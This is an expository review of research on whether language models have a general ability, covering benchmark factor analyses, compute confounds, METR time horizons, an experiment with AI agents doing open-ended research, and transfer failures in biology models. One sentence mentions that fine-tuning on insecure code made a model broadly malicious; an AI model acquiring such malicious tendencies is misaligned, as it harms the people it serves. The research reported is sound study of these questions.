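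This doesn't mean that models' abilities are more general than people's. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests covered less than a full set of human intelligence tests, leaving out spatial ability, for example. Many of the tests were also very long, which makes scores more reliable and correlations higher. Among the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models on eight tests. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a common factor also accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests.

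### Could size explain it?

Models differ enormously in how much computation went into training them, and this alone could make their scores rise together. Within each family of models with similar training, Ruan and his co-authors found that the main component closely followed

a × log(training computation) + b

where *a* and *b* differ between families. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, those who read better also tend to throw a ball farther, because both skills improve with age. To find out whether reading and throwing have anything else in common, one would have to compare pupils of the same age.

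Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar comparison for 4,395 openly available models, using 19 sets of problems on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. Kearns predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, then calculated the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Using these differences instead of the original scores lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so the number of parameters explained some of the correlation, but not most of it.

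Part of the remaining 0.48 could still come from training computation, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. If two models each have 7 billion parameters, but one trains on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, the second uses 7.5 times as much computation. Kearns's method treats them as the same size. Many open models are also modified copies of others, so the 4,395 models provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

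Kearns also reports that taking account of size removes the dominant factor, but rescaling the scores seems to be what broke it up. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. The preferred analysis included size and also rescaled the scores, to allow for the way they level off near the top and bottom. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Rescaling without including size gave almost the same result, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the correction for size added little.

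In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the effect of release date instead. Among 19 models with scores on the same five tests, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Newer models usually have more training computation, but they also benefit from better data and methods, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of computation either.

Krakauer argues that the common factor has weakened since models began using extended reasoning. It accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests before the change and 64% after it. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples, eight models for the first figure and four for the second, are too small to confirm a change. Some of the tests had also become easy for the best models, and when models all score close to full marks, chance has more influence on their ranking.

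Even if training computation explained the whole correlation between skills, models could still have a general ability. More training might raise one ability that improves every score, or it might improve history, mathematics and coding separately. In the first case, controlling for computation would also remove the evidence of the general ability researchers were looking for.

### What remains after the common factor

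The research organisation Epoch AI describes these two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, developers can only raise a single underlying ability, which improves every skill. In the contingent world, developers have to improve each skill separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. Scores rise together in both worlds, so the common factor looks much the same.

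Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the variation in benchmark scores left over after the main component, which accounted for about half of the total. The next component gave high weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

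Anthropic had focused on making Claude good at programming and other multi-step work. If this had raised a single underlying ability, Claude should have become equally strong in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI therefore counts the result as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight because the second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are.

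In Epoch AI's table of benchmark correlations, tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, have a median correlation of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for tests in the same category. This would be expected if one general ability underlies the different skills, but also if every developer trains for every category. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different skills benefit from different ways of allocating computation, which is hard to explain if there is only one ability to improve.

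Psychologists also disagree about what the common factor means in people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that it can arise without any general ability if each test depends on many small processes and different tests share some of them. The same could be true of language models. Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9, which was active in sums, journal citations and astronomical tables, could improve scores on several tests without being a general ability.

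Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that no model has trained for and checking whether its scores correlate with the common factor. But outsiders can't tell which tests are unusual for a model, which also makes the ARC-AGI-3 scores hard to interpret.

### How long a task can models complete?

Sutskever contrasted models' high test scores with their small effect on the economy. The non-profit METR tries to measure something closer to useful work. It records how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

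METR estimates this by fitting a curve of the form

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)ᵇ

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 1 and a model has a horizon of two hours. Its odds on a two-hour task are even, while on an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, a 20% chance of success.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier. A correction in March reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with this rise. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

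Such a model completes most of the tasks, so METR has to extend the curve beyond them to find where success would fall to 50%. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, and *b* is known to be 1. A model that completes eight of them would have an estimated horizon of 64 hours. The estimate would be 37 hours if it completed seven and 144 hours if it completed nine.

A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean better generalisation. A model with a 6.7% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work will complete about half of all ten-hour tasks. If its developers halve this rate, its horizon will double to about twenty hours, even if it can't do any new kind of work. A harness that preserves more of the model's notes could have the same effect. The horizon is therefore a useful measure of how long a model can keep working on tasks like METR's, but it gives little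 evidence of how well the model would cope with unfamiliar ones.

### Research without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models work that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task by itself. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. The agents couldn't look up the papers' findings because these weren't yet public.

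Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, more money for experiments and full web access. The agents completed all the engineering, searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped mainly by fixing a bug in the harness, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

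One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one version received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. Some minor findings did interest them, including that training a model only on the style of harmful answers didn't make it broadly malicious, unlike training on the insecure code in Betley's experiments.

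Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but rejected them after tests too small to be convincing. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting shift from a model's internal activity, found they failed, and concluded that no such signal would help, a conclusion its reviewer called a huge leap.

The agents then kept their weaker approaches despite repeated criticism. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This resembles a perseverative error, but the agents had also given up their first ideas too easily, so they seem to have been bad at judging when to change course,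 not just reluctant to change.

The agents had everything they needed to run better experiments and left more than half of their model budget unspent, so missing tools can't explain their failures. Memory may have contributed, since the agents ignored instructions about how long to explore and how many pages to write, and might have followed them better in a harness that kept reminding them. However, when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness was probably not the main cause.

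Missing context is harder to rule out. The original authors had spent months on their questions and knew what other researchers in their field would find convincing. The agents had the published literature and the conference's criteria, but no experienced colleague to tell them when an idea deserved more time. Giving capable researchers from another field the same questions, time and resources could help separate a lack of such experience from poor judgement, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

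The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. This probably didn't change the overall verdict, because the agents' own reviews were negative too. Two projects are too few to show how often agents would fail at research, and newer models have come out since.

The split between engineering and judgement fits Sutskever's view. Developers can reward a model for code that runs, but no program can reliably check whether an idea is worth pursuing. If practice at engineering carried over fully to judgement, the agents should have chosen their experiments better. Amodei could reply that some of it may have carried over, since the experiment didn't compare older models with newer ones.

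### How often people have to step in

OpenAI reported more success with better-defined research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's article *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

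This figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often an agent can finish a task alone. Suppose 100 tasks succeed, 45 of them without help. The agents completed 41% of tasks alone if they attempted 110, but only 22.5% if they attempted 200.

The reason for each intervention also matters. A person might give an agent access to a file, remind it of a decision made hours earlier, or tell it that its whole approach won't work. The first supplies a missing tool and the second makes up for poor memory. Only the third suggests that the agent chose its method badly. Without a breakdown by reason, the figure shows that people are still involved in much of the work, but not what the agents can't do.

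### Moving to new field conditions

Biologists have clearer evidence that a trained model can fail when moved to a new place, although their models are much narrower than language models. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) give the example of a network that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Its developers trained it on more than 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from the same sources, but its accuracy on other collections from the same region fell as low as 36%.

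The task stayed the same, but the backgrounds, distances, camera angles and species changed with the location, so this is a failure to handle distribution shift rather than to learn a new task. Some errors could also come from missing context. An ecologist who sees a blurred brown shape may know which animals live in that valley and can look at the photographs taken just before and after. A network that receives only one image lacks this information, and it has no correct label for an animal outside its training categories.

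Training on images from many places may help, but researchers disagree about how much. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of such camera systems, notes that some studies report steep losses at new locations, while others report acceptable results from models with broad training data. The network that fell to 36% had trained on images from 18 studies, so a large and varied collection does not guarantee good performance at new locations.

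Models that don't use images can fail in the same way. *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis* examines models that estimate the quantity of microbes in a sample from the types present. The models explained about 30% of the variation in new samples from the laboratories that supplied their training data. On independent datasets, they did worse than always guessing the training average.

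Some of that failure came from changes in the inputs. The datasets contained different microbes, and laboratories had preserved their samples differently or used different versions of the software that names the microbes. If a new version renames a microbe, a model with a fixed list of names can no longer use that measurement, even if the biological relationship it learned still holds. Translating the names back might fix this without further training, whereas a real difference between two populations would require the model to generalise.

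O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most published measures of how well such models transfer are severely misleading unless the conditions of use are tightly constrained. That is a strong claim to base on a handful of examples and no new experiments. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that researchers should publish the images behind their accuracy figures and provide online tools that let biologists try a model on their own photographs before relying on it.
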